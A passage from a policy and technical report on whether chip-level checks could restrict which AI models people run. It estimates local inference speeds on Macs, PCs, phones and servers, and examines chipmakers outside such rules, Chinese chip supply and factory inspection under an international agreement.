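| High-end Android phone | 16 GB | 57–60 GB/s | 24 billion |

The desktop figure assumes two channels of ordinary DDR5-5600 memory:

2 channels × 8 bytes × 5.6 billion transfers a second ≈ 90 GB/s

Apple's bandwidth figures appear in 9to5Mac's *Apple shows how much faster the M5 runs local LLMs* (2025) and FutureFive's *Apple unveils Mac Studio with M5 chips for AI workloads* (2026). The Ryzen figure is from Jun, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroMosaic*, who list only 128 GB/s for two smaller chips in the same family. The phone's bandwidth is a measurement by Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*

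On a phone, the practical limit is well below 24 billion parameters, because the operating system and other apps need memory too. *T-MAN* (2025) describes a program that ran out of memory with 8-billion-parameter models on a 12 GB phone. The program kept two copies of the weights, one at 8 bits for processing the prompt and one at 4 bits for generating the answer, which together would take up all 12 GB.

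### Predicted and measured speeds

The next table compares each machine's measured speed with its bandwidth divided by the size of the weights it reads per token.

| Machine | Model and number format | Software | Predicted limit (tokens per second) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon Gold 6454S CPUs | DeepSeek R1, 4-bit | llama.cpp | 33 | 4.5 |
| Mac with M2 Pro | Qwen3-4B, 16-bit (BF16) | MLX | 25 | 21 |
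| Mac with M2 Pro | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | MLX | 100 | 57 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, integrated GPU | Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | llama.cpp | 7.3 | About 5 |
| Xiaomi 15 phone, CPU | Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | llama.cpp | 15–16 | 13.2 |

The evidence is best for the phone, because Cai and colleagues measured both its bandwidth and its speed. The Mac results come from *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026). The Ryzen figure comes from informal tests that owners published in 2025. The developers of KTransformers, a program for running large models partly on CPUs, reported the Xeon result in early 2025 as a baseline for their own software, so they had no reason to tune it.

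The server falls far short of its limit. Each of its two processors has its own half of the memory and reaches the other half over a slower link, so a program that places the weights badly wastes much of the bandwidth. On the Ryzen, part of the gap comes from the format, because a typical "4-bit" file of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 42 GB rather than 35 GB.

The M2 Pro gets closer to its bandwidth limit at 16 bits than at 4 bits, because some of the work for each token takes the same time whatever the size of the weights, and that work takes up a larger share of the total when the weights are quicker to read. Bandwidth is still the main influence on speed. Apple's M5 has 28% more bandwidth than the M4, and it generated text 19–27% faster in Apple's own MLX tests. Those tests covered Qwen models at 16 and 4 bits and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B in the 4-bit MXFP4 format.

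Phone NPUs complicate the prediction. Qualcomm's GENIE software ran Qwen2.5-7B on the Xiaomi 15's NPU at 13.6 tokens a second, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate results. Cai and colleagues measured 39.7 GB/s on the NPU's ordinary path to memory, which would allow only about 10. But the NPU can also copy data into a small memory beside its arithmetic circuits, at up to 74 GB/s. The measured speed implies

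13.6 × 3.8 GB ≈ 52 GB/s

so GENIE presumably uses the faster path. Its 16-bit format also made the model about 20% worse at predicting text, by a standard measure called perplexity.

The NPU therefore generated text hardly any faster than the phone's CPU, and with some smaller models it was much slower. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) also found that neither the CPU nor the NPU was faster with every model. Small models run quickly on both. Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits reached 70 tokens a second on the Xiaomi's CPU in llama.cpp. *T-MAN* reached 49 tokens a second on an older Snapdragon chip's NPU with BitNet-2B, a model with 2-bit weights. Cai and colleagues cooled the phones before each test and kept the screens off, so long sessions in normal use could be slower.

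Long conversations slow every machine down, because the chip also has to read stored results for each earlier token. According to Yemets and colleagues, these take up 144 MiB for Qwen3-4B after 1,024 tokens and 4,608 MiB after 32,768. By then the chip reads more than twice as much for the conversation as for the 4-bit weights, and the M2 Pro's limit falls from 100 tokens a second to

200 ÷ (2 + 4.8) ≈ 29

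Other designs need much less memory. Gemma-3-4B stores 756 MiB at the same length because most of its layers keep only the latest 1,024 tokens.

One way around the bandwidth limit is to guess several tokens with little computation, then have the main model check them all in one pass. Yemets and colleagues tested six such methods in MLX on an M2 Pro and an M3 Ultra, using Qwen3-4B at 4 and 16 bits. None made the whole task faster, although the methods' developers had reported speedups of 2–6 times, mostly on Nvidia GPUs. The test used long prompts and short answers, which left little generation time to save, so the methods might help more in other uses.

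### Why mixture-of-experts models suit these machines

Mixture-of-experts models suit a machine with a lot of memory and modest bandwidth, because the chip reads only some of the stored weights for each token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that DeepSeek V3 selects 8 of 256 routed experts at a time and uses about one eighteenth of its 671 billion parameters. R1 has the same architecture. At 4 bits, an M5 Ultra with 512 GB of memory could hold the whole model, with a limit of

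1,200 ÷ 18.5 ≈ 65 tokens per second

An ordinary model of the same size would be limited to 3.6.

Cheaper machines benefit just as much from mixture-of-experts models. In the informal Ryzen tests, Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model ran at about 70 tokens a second at 4 bits in llama.cpp, compared with about 5 for the ordinary 70-billion-parameter model. On a desktop CPU with 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the limit is 60 tokens a second for the same Qwen3 model and under 6 for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

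Memory has become expensive, though. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* lists a 256 GB version at $11,299, which is $3,800 more than the equivalent M3 Ultra model. Clubic's *On a testé le Mac Studio M5 Ultra à 14 000 €* expected the 512 GB version to cost about €25,000 or more in France.

### Why long prompts take so long

When a chip reads a prompt, unlike when it writes an answer, it processes many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The M2 Ultra trails an H100 by much more in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) lists the M2 Ultra at 800 GB/s of bandwidth and 27 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. An H100 has about four times the bandwidth but performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 36 times as many.

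A mixture-of-experts model also loses part of its advantage here, because the tokens in a long prompt use different experts and the chip has to read nearly all of the weights. It still needs less arithmetic than an ordinary model of the same size.

In Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, an M5 Ultra running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 2 bits in llama.cpp took 10 to 25 minutes to read the longest prompts. Two linked DGX Spark-type machines, small desktops with an Nvidia chip, read them in under five minutes using a faster program, TensorFold. The Xeon server was slower still. It read R1 prompts at about 10 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token prompt would take about 16 minutes.

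Chipmakers are reducing this weakness. Apple's M5 chips add matrix circuits to each GPU core. *BaseRT* (2026) found that these circuits greatly speed up prompt reading on an M5 Pro, but memory bandwidth still limits writing speed. Phone NPUs also speed up prompt reading. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Xiaomi's NPU read 1,021 tokens a second in GENIE, while its CPU read 55 in llama.cpp. At those speeds, a 4,000-token prompt would take about 4 seconds on the NPU and 73 on the CPU.

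On one of AMD's smaller Ryzen chips, the NPU running Llama3-8B with 4-bit weights read long prompts up to twice as fast as the integrated GPU did in llama.cpp, according to *TileFuse* (2026). Software can also save the results from earlier in a conversation, so the chip reads only the new part. When Yemets and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on MLX, it cut the time for the ninth turn by 57%.

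### Could a CPU refuse a model?

A CPU runs whatever program its owner installs, and a language model uses the same multiplication and addition as other programs. Intel and AMD sign the low-level code inside their processors, so they could add a check for restricted models that owners couldn't alter. But the check would have to distinguish a model's instructions from those of browsers, databases and games. It could flag programs that repeatedly read the same tens of gigabytes, but some databases do this too, and an owner could disguise the pattern by mixing in other work.

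Some server CPUs have special matrix circuits, which *HiNa-MoE* (2026) uses to run mixture-of-experts models. Blocking these circuits would slow down prompt processing but, as on a GPU, would do little to stop a single user. The remaining option is to make every PC run only signed programs, much as games consoles do, but then people could no longer run programs they had written themselves.

A check on one part of a chip may not stop a model from running on another part. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that an Apple chip's CPU, GPU and neural processor all share one memory. If a check blocked a model on the GPU, the owner could run the same weights on the CPU without copying them. In MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, any operation can run on either the CPU or the GPU.

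### Macs and Ryzen PCs

Apple is better placed than any PC maker to add a check, because it designs the chips and writes the firmware and the operating system. On iPhones it already decides which apps most people can install. It could require every app that runs language models to check a model's hash before running it, although owners with a Mac could avoid this requirement by compiling an app and installing it on their own phone.

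Macs are much more open. Yemets and colleagues wrote and ran their own GPU kernels on Macs, and MLX is open source. Apple's software translates these kernels for the GPU, so Apple could inspect them, but it would have the same trouble as Nvidia telling a model from other work. Apple could restrict Macs to approved apps, as on the iPhone, but programmers would have little reason to buy one. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study for Google, also warns that closed AI hardware makes owners depend on a single company's security work.

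AMD gives programmers low-level access to both the GPU and the NPU in its Ryzen chips, which is partly why Jun and colleagues chose them. An open-source toolkit called IRON lets anyone write kernels for the NPU, and volunteers have used it to write some for 4-bit models. AMD would have to reverse this approach to restrict which models the chips run. It could require signatures for NPU kernels in future, but the CPU could still run the models.

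### Phone neural processors

A phone's NPU looks like the easiest of these processors to restrict. Three of the five programs that Cai and colleagues compared run models on it through Qualcomm's closed software. After a conversion step puts the weights in a known layout, GENIE gives this software the model's whole sequence of operations. Qualcomm could therefore check a model's hash or signature at that point without guessing which bytes are weights.

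llama.cpp brings its own open-source kernels. *Tandem* (2026) describes how llama.cpp loads a library onto the NPU through FastRPC, Qualcomm's channel between the CPU and the NPU. Qualcomm's development tools let apps load unsigned libraries with limited privileges. Qualcomm could withdraw that permission on new phones, and owners would struggle to bypass a signature check in the NPU itself.

They could use the CPU instead. With Qwen2.5-7B, this would reduce the Xiaomi's writing speed only from 13.6 to 13.2 tokens a second, although the phone would read prompts far more slowly. A check on the CPU would depend on the phone's operating system, which some owners can replace or modify. Cai and colleagues chose Xiaomi phones partly because they are easy to root, which means taking full control of the operating system.

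Two designs for trusted execution on NPUs protect a secret model from other software but still let ordinary tasks run any model. Feng, Feng and colleagues describe both in *sNPU*. The first, from one phone maker, switches the whole NPU into a secure mode while it runs a protected task. The second, which they propose, isolates secure tasks from ordinary ones running at the same time, and their prototype on a reprogrammable chip needed less than 1% more hardware. Both designs check which memory addresses a task may use, not what the weights there contain. *sNPU* could enforce an allowlist only if its trusted software refused every ordinary task that used unapproved weights. It also doesn't address physical attacks.

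### What works without a discrete GPU

The measured speeds are enough for most conversations. The next table uses them to estimate how long each model would take to write a 500-token answer and the 10,000 tokens a reasoning model might write before it finishes. The estimates ignore the time to process the prompt and the slowdown in long conversations. Only R1 and Qwen3-4B can reason in this way, so the last column is hypothetical for the other two models.

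| Machine, model and software | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| M2 Pro, Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, MLX | 9 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Xiaomi 15 CPU, Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, llama.cpp | 38 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits, llama.cpp | 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Two Xeon CPUs, DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits, llama.cpp | 111 seconds | 37 minutes |

Energy is not much of an obstacle either, even on a phone. A OnePlus 15's chip used about 0.44 joules per token when running Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits on the CPU in llama.cpp. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would use less than 1% of a typical phone battery.

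Tasks that require the model to read a lot of text are less practical. A coding agent, which works through a programming task on its own, might read 100,000 tokens of files, which would take the Xeon server almost three hours with R1. Smaller models on newer chips are usable for such work. With Qwen 3.8 27B in llama.cpp, the M5 Ultra finished Tom's Hardware's set of agent tasks in just under half the time a single DGX Spark-type machine needed.

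Serving many people takes far more arithmetic. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a minute for a 70-billion-parameter model, each with a 2,000-token prompt. At two operations per weight for each token, reading the prompts alone requires

1,000 × 2,000 × 2 × 70 billion ÷ 60 ≈ 4,700 trillion operations per second

At their peak rates, that would take 5 H100s or 172 M2 Ultras. Apple says the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's peak AI computing power. If the M3 Ultra was about as fast as the M2 Ultra, the service would need 40 M5 Ultras, which would cost over $450,000 with 256 GB each. Real machines run below their peak rates, so all three chip counts are too low.

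A rule limited to discrete GPUs would therefore make a large forbidden service more expensive to run, though each faster generation of Apple's chips would reduce the added expense. The rule would do very little to stop one person from using a downloaded model.

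## Chipmakers outside the rules

A check on new chips works only if every company that sells adequate chips includes it. If one large seller leaves it out, people who want to run forbidden models can buy from that seller, and so can people who dislike the check. A company has more to gain by refusing to add the check as more of its competitors adopt it.

A limit on training leading models mainly has to cover the makers of the fastest data-center chips. A rule about running downloaded models has to cover more companies, because a fairly fast chip with enough memory can run them, and even companies years behind Nvidia can make such chips.

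### Which chipmakers a rule could bind

| Chipmakers | Examples | How a rule could reach them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American designers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Apple, Qualcomm, and companies such as Google and Amazon that design custom chips | US law applies directly | The US would first need to adopt such a rule |
| Designers in allied countries | MediaTek in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea | Their own governments, American design software, or the foundries that make their chips | US export rules mostly control where chips go, not what they do |
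| Chinese designers that use Chinese foundries | Huawei and, apparently, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Hygon | Chinese law | Other governments can limit their output but can't make them add a check |

Foundries are factories that make chips for other companies. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple. In 2020, the United States barred foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. A similar rule could require foundries to refuse to make any AI chip that doesn't check which models it runs. But a foundry receives only the layout of a chip's circuits. It could confirm that the layout contained an approved security processor, but not that the designer's firmware would later use that processor.

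CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that only a few allied countries would need to coordinate, because their companies make up the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips. It names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners. This may still be true of the most advanced chips, but less advanced ones can also run strong open-weight models.

Chinese chipmakers also rely on foundries that need imported machines. The Match Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defense bill, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China by companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. According to Eastland, negotiators softened a ban on servicing existing machines, so the companies would instead need US permission to service them. These measures could reduce the number of chips China makes, but they would not add hardware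 to those chips that restricts which AI models they run.

### What Chinese companies sell

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. The specifications and target dates in the next table come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The speed limit is the bandwidth divided by 35 GB, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

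| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Speed limit (tokens per second) | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 46 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 114 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | 288 GB | 9,600 GB/s | 274 | Planned for early 2027 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 137 | Late 2023 |

Even the slowest of these chips is fast enough for one user. Three of them could hold DeepSeek V3's weights at 4 bits. But the first card Huawei launched with the 950PR has only 112 GB of memory, so its owner would need four cards to leave room for a conversation.

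The best sales figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Companies shipped 2.008 million data-center AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5% (about 100,000 chips), Baidu's chip unit 4% and Hygon 3% (about 60,000).

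Revenue is growing quickly at the smaller companies, but it is a poor guide to how many AI chips they sell. Hygon's third-quarter revenue rose 45% to 5.9 billion yuan, according to City News Service's *Hygon Posts 38% Surge in Q3 Profit on Domestic Chip Demand*, but this includes its ordinary processors. Cambricon's revenue doubled to 3.5 billion yuan in the same quarter. It has also set a target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, as 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, reports. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Cambricon will finish 2026 with about 13 billion yuan, and the target will require

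(100 − 13) ÷ 2 ≈ 43.5 billion yuan a year

in 2027 and 2028, more than three times as much. Its inventory of 11.7 billion yuan suggests that it is preparing for strong growth, but the target itself says little about how many chips it can get made.

Moore Threads made gaming graphics cards before moving into AI chips. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.55 billion yuan, more than 18 times the figure a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*. It is one of the few Chinese GPU companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Its S80 gaming card has 16 GB of memory, enough to hold a 24-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and leave a quarter of the memory free.

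**Memory** is the main shortage. The United States has barred the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from selling it to China since December 2024. No Chinese company can yet make it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Reportedly, only 20–30% of the newest HBM from CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, is usable, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who manufactures it. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a new Huawei design that bonds whole wafers together, which requires great precision and could reduce the share of usable chips.

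Chips that only run finished models can use ordinary laptop memory instead. CXMT makes a type called LPDDR5X that performs up to 10.667 billion transfers a second. With a connection 32 bytes wide, as on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip would have

32 × 10.667 ≈ 341 GB/s

of bandwidth, enough for almost 10 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model. A shortage of HBM therefore restricts large-scale training much more than private use.

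**Software** used to be another obstacle, because developers wrote most AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA. Cambricon says it has adapted its software to the main Chinese open models, including GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, according to Global Times' *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*. Moore Threads says it supports new versions of these models on the day they come out. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that DeepSeek has also released tools that make Huawei's chips easier to program. Most of these are the companies' own claims, and a supported model may still run slowly. But someone who wants to run a popular model no longer has to write much code for the chip.

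**Sales abroad** are small. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't meet demand even in China. It supplies limited numbers of its products to some countries where demand is especially strong, and individuals can sometimes get them through resellers. In 2025, some hobbyists outside China paid less than $2,000 for the Atlas 300I Duo, a Huawei card with 96 GB of memory for running trained models.

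### China's questions to Nvidia

China objected to on-chip controls before any US law required them. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and published its essay against kill switches a few days later.

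The denial did not restore sales. Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator advised large technology companies to give up another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Vedomosti's *Китайский разработчик чипов для ИИ Moore Threads планирует листинг в Гонконге* (2026). In December, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, but TRT World reported that analysts doubted whether Beijing would let companies buy it. Chinese companies need approval to import Nvidia's chips, and by summer 2026 H200 shipments to China had brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 there.

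It is hard to say how much the fear of on-chip controls contributed to Beijing's push for domestic chips. ServerNews attributes the push mainly to an earlier US ban on the H20, which showed Chinese companies that their supply could end suddenly. The accusation of backdoors also gave Beijing a security reason for a policy that helps Huawei.

A real license check would make the accusation much more credible. According to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, Xu said that China could not accept a future in which others decide whether to sell it chips. Under Petrie's licenses, a foreign regulator would also decide every week or so whether chips China had already bought could keep working.

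### Do controls drive buyers to Chinese chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's CEO, argues that US restrictions have handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He says Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% in early 2026. The first figure is Nvidia's own and the two may not measure the same thing, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen a long way. A model check could likewise push buyers toward other chipmakers if they don't want Washington to decide what they may run.

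IDC's figures can also be used to work out whether Chinese products replaced the missing ones. GPU shipments in China fell 26% to 991,000, while shipments of other AI chips rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million. The changes from a year earlier were therefore about

991,000 − 991,000 ÷ 0.74 ≈ −350,000 GPUs

1,016,000 − 1,016,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ +450,000 other chips

Huawei, Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu supplied 95% of the second group. The number of chips they supplied more than made up for the fall in the number of GPUs.

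They made up for less of the lost computing power. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 950PR at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H200 at 4,000 trillion, but the H200 figure seems to include the extra speed from skipping zeros. Without that, the H200 performs about 2,000 trillion, about twice as many as the 950PR.

Nvidia's remaining share is also hard to interpret. The Standard reports that Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero in August. Eastland gives $2.4 billion for sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October. If Nvidia shipped chips at the rate IDC found earlier in the year, the average price would be

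$2.4 billion ÷ 339,000 ≈ $7,100

which is far below the price of a top data-center GPU. IDC may therefore have counted many cheaper cards. It didn't specify which products it included, or whether it counted smuggled ones.

The usual reply to Huang is that China can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Xu's comments and the shortage of HBM support this. Analysts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say Chinese companies still often train models on American chips. Forecasts of supply growth differ widely. IDC expects shipments of AI chips in China to rise 19% in 2026, while the research firm TrendForce expects high-end shipments to rise 83% to 5 million, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The firms probably define the market differently, and both totals include foreign chips.

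Huang's argument fits the evidence from China, where the switch is well under way. The argument about capacity is stronger for the rest of the world, because a company in Brazil or Indonesia that disliked a check on Nvidia's chips would have trouble getting thousands of chips from Huawei instead. This could change in a few years. CXMT plans limited production of its newest HBM by the end of 2026 and an expansion in 2027, and Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months.

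But these figures show the effect of export bans and Chinese purchasing policy, not of on-chip checks, which nobody has tried. CNAS cites the risk of losing customers as a reason to adopt such checks. If chips could enforce narrow rules themselves, Washington might not need broad bans, and American companies could sell more abroad. This would work only if customers preferred a restricted American chip to no American chip, and Beijing's response to the H20 suggests that China might not.

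An American check would now put few Chinese sales at risk. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and another measure in the defense package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### One chip or ten thousand

Suppose manufacturers sell 10 million suitable new chips a year, and companies that include the check supply 95% of them. The number without the check is

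10 million × 0.05 = 500,000

Most of these would go to large customers in the countries that make them. If 5% reached buyers elsewhere, 25,000 would be available on the open market. The next table varies the share that comes from companies bound by the rules.

| Share from bound companies | Chips without the check | On the open market | What a buyer of 10,000 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 million | 100,000 | 10% of a year's supply |
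| 95% | 500,000 | 25,000 | 40% of a year's supply |
| 99% | 100,000 | 5,000 | Two years' supply |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 500 | 20 years' supply |

A buyer who needs one chip could find it in every row. Even in the last row, 500 chips would be for sale, and the buyer would only have to outbid someone for one of them. Used chips from before the rule would make it even easier to get one.

Buying 10,000 chips would be much harder, because at 95% coverage such a large order would push up prices and intelligence agencies would probably notice it. But these obstacles apply only to buyers outside the producing country. In China, Moore Threads and the cloud company JD Cloud plan to build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and they don't have to hide it.

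The supply abroad could also grow quickly. In early 2026, Huawei was shipping AI chips at a rate of about 1.1 million a year. Exporting 1% of them would supply 11,000 chips, enough for one large project or thousands of individuals.

A small buyer may not need to buy a chip, because a cloud company in a country without the rule could rent out an unrestricted one by the hour to customers anywhere. The company would monitor those customers only if it wanted to or its government required it.

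The share also depends on the model's size. Many phones and laptops have chips that can run a model with 8 billion parameters, so the rule would have to apply to MediaTek as well as Huawei.

### An agreement among producing countries

If China joined, an agreement could cover nearly all new high-end chips. Aarne and Petrie think it would eventually need an international body with three main tasks: agreeing on a trusted design, deciding which chips need it, and overseeing the system. Oversight would include inspecting production and keeping a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers.

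Factories are a good place to inspect because advanced ones are few, expensive and hard to hide. But inspectors would have to account for their output very precisely. A standard wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, has room for about 60 of the largest AI chips. If half of them work, 10,000 secret chips require

10,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 333 wafers

A factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month makes 240,000 a year, so the secret chips would take up only 0.14% of its output. A manager could hide them by reporting that many wafers as defective. Inspectors could make this harder by also counting HBM and finished packages, since an advanced AI chip needs both. To stop a manager from diverting even one chip, inspectors would have to track every wafer and make sure workers destroyed the rejects.

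Inspectors would also have to confirm that each chip contained the agreed security hardware. Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to give rival countries confidence in the hardware's design. The countries could review an existing design, which would be quick, but commercial security hardware often depends on the manufacturer's secret technology and doesn't have to withstand attacks by a hostile government. Using an open-source security chip design such as OpenTitan would avoid much of this problem.

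An open design could still contain a hidden weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival countries could design the hardware together from the start and justify each choice to one another. They think this may be especially necessary for the secure enclosure, because physical protection is harder to verify than software.

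If the two sides couldn't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor, as in the paired design from the flexHEG section. Both would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie warn against having each side build its rival's guarantee processors, because it could hide a flaw in the license system and use it to disable the rival's chips. China made a similar accusation against Nvidia in 2025.

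The two sides would also have to agree on which models to block. An American denylist could require Huawei's chips to refuse models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). A limit on the size of training runs might be easier to negotiate, because it wouldn't single out models that one country had already published.
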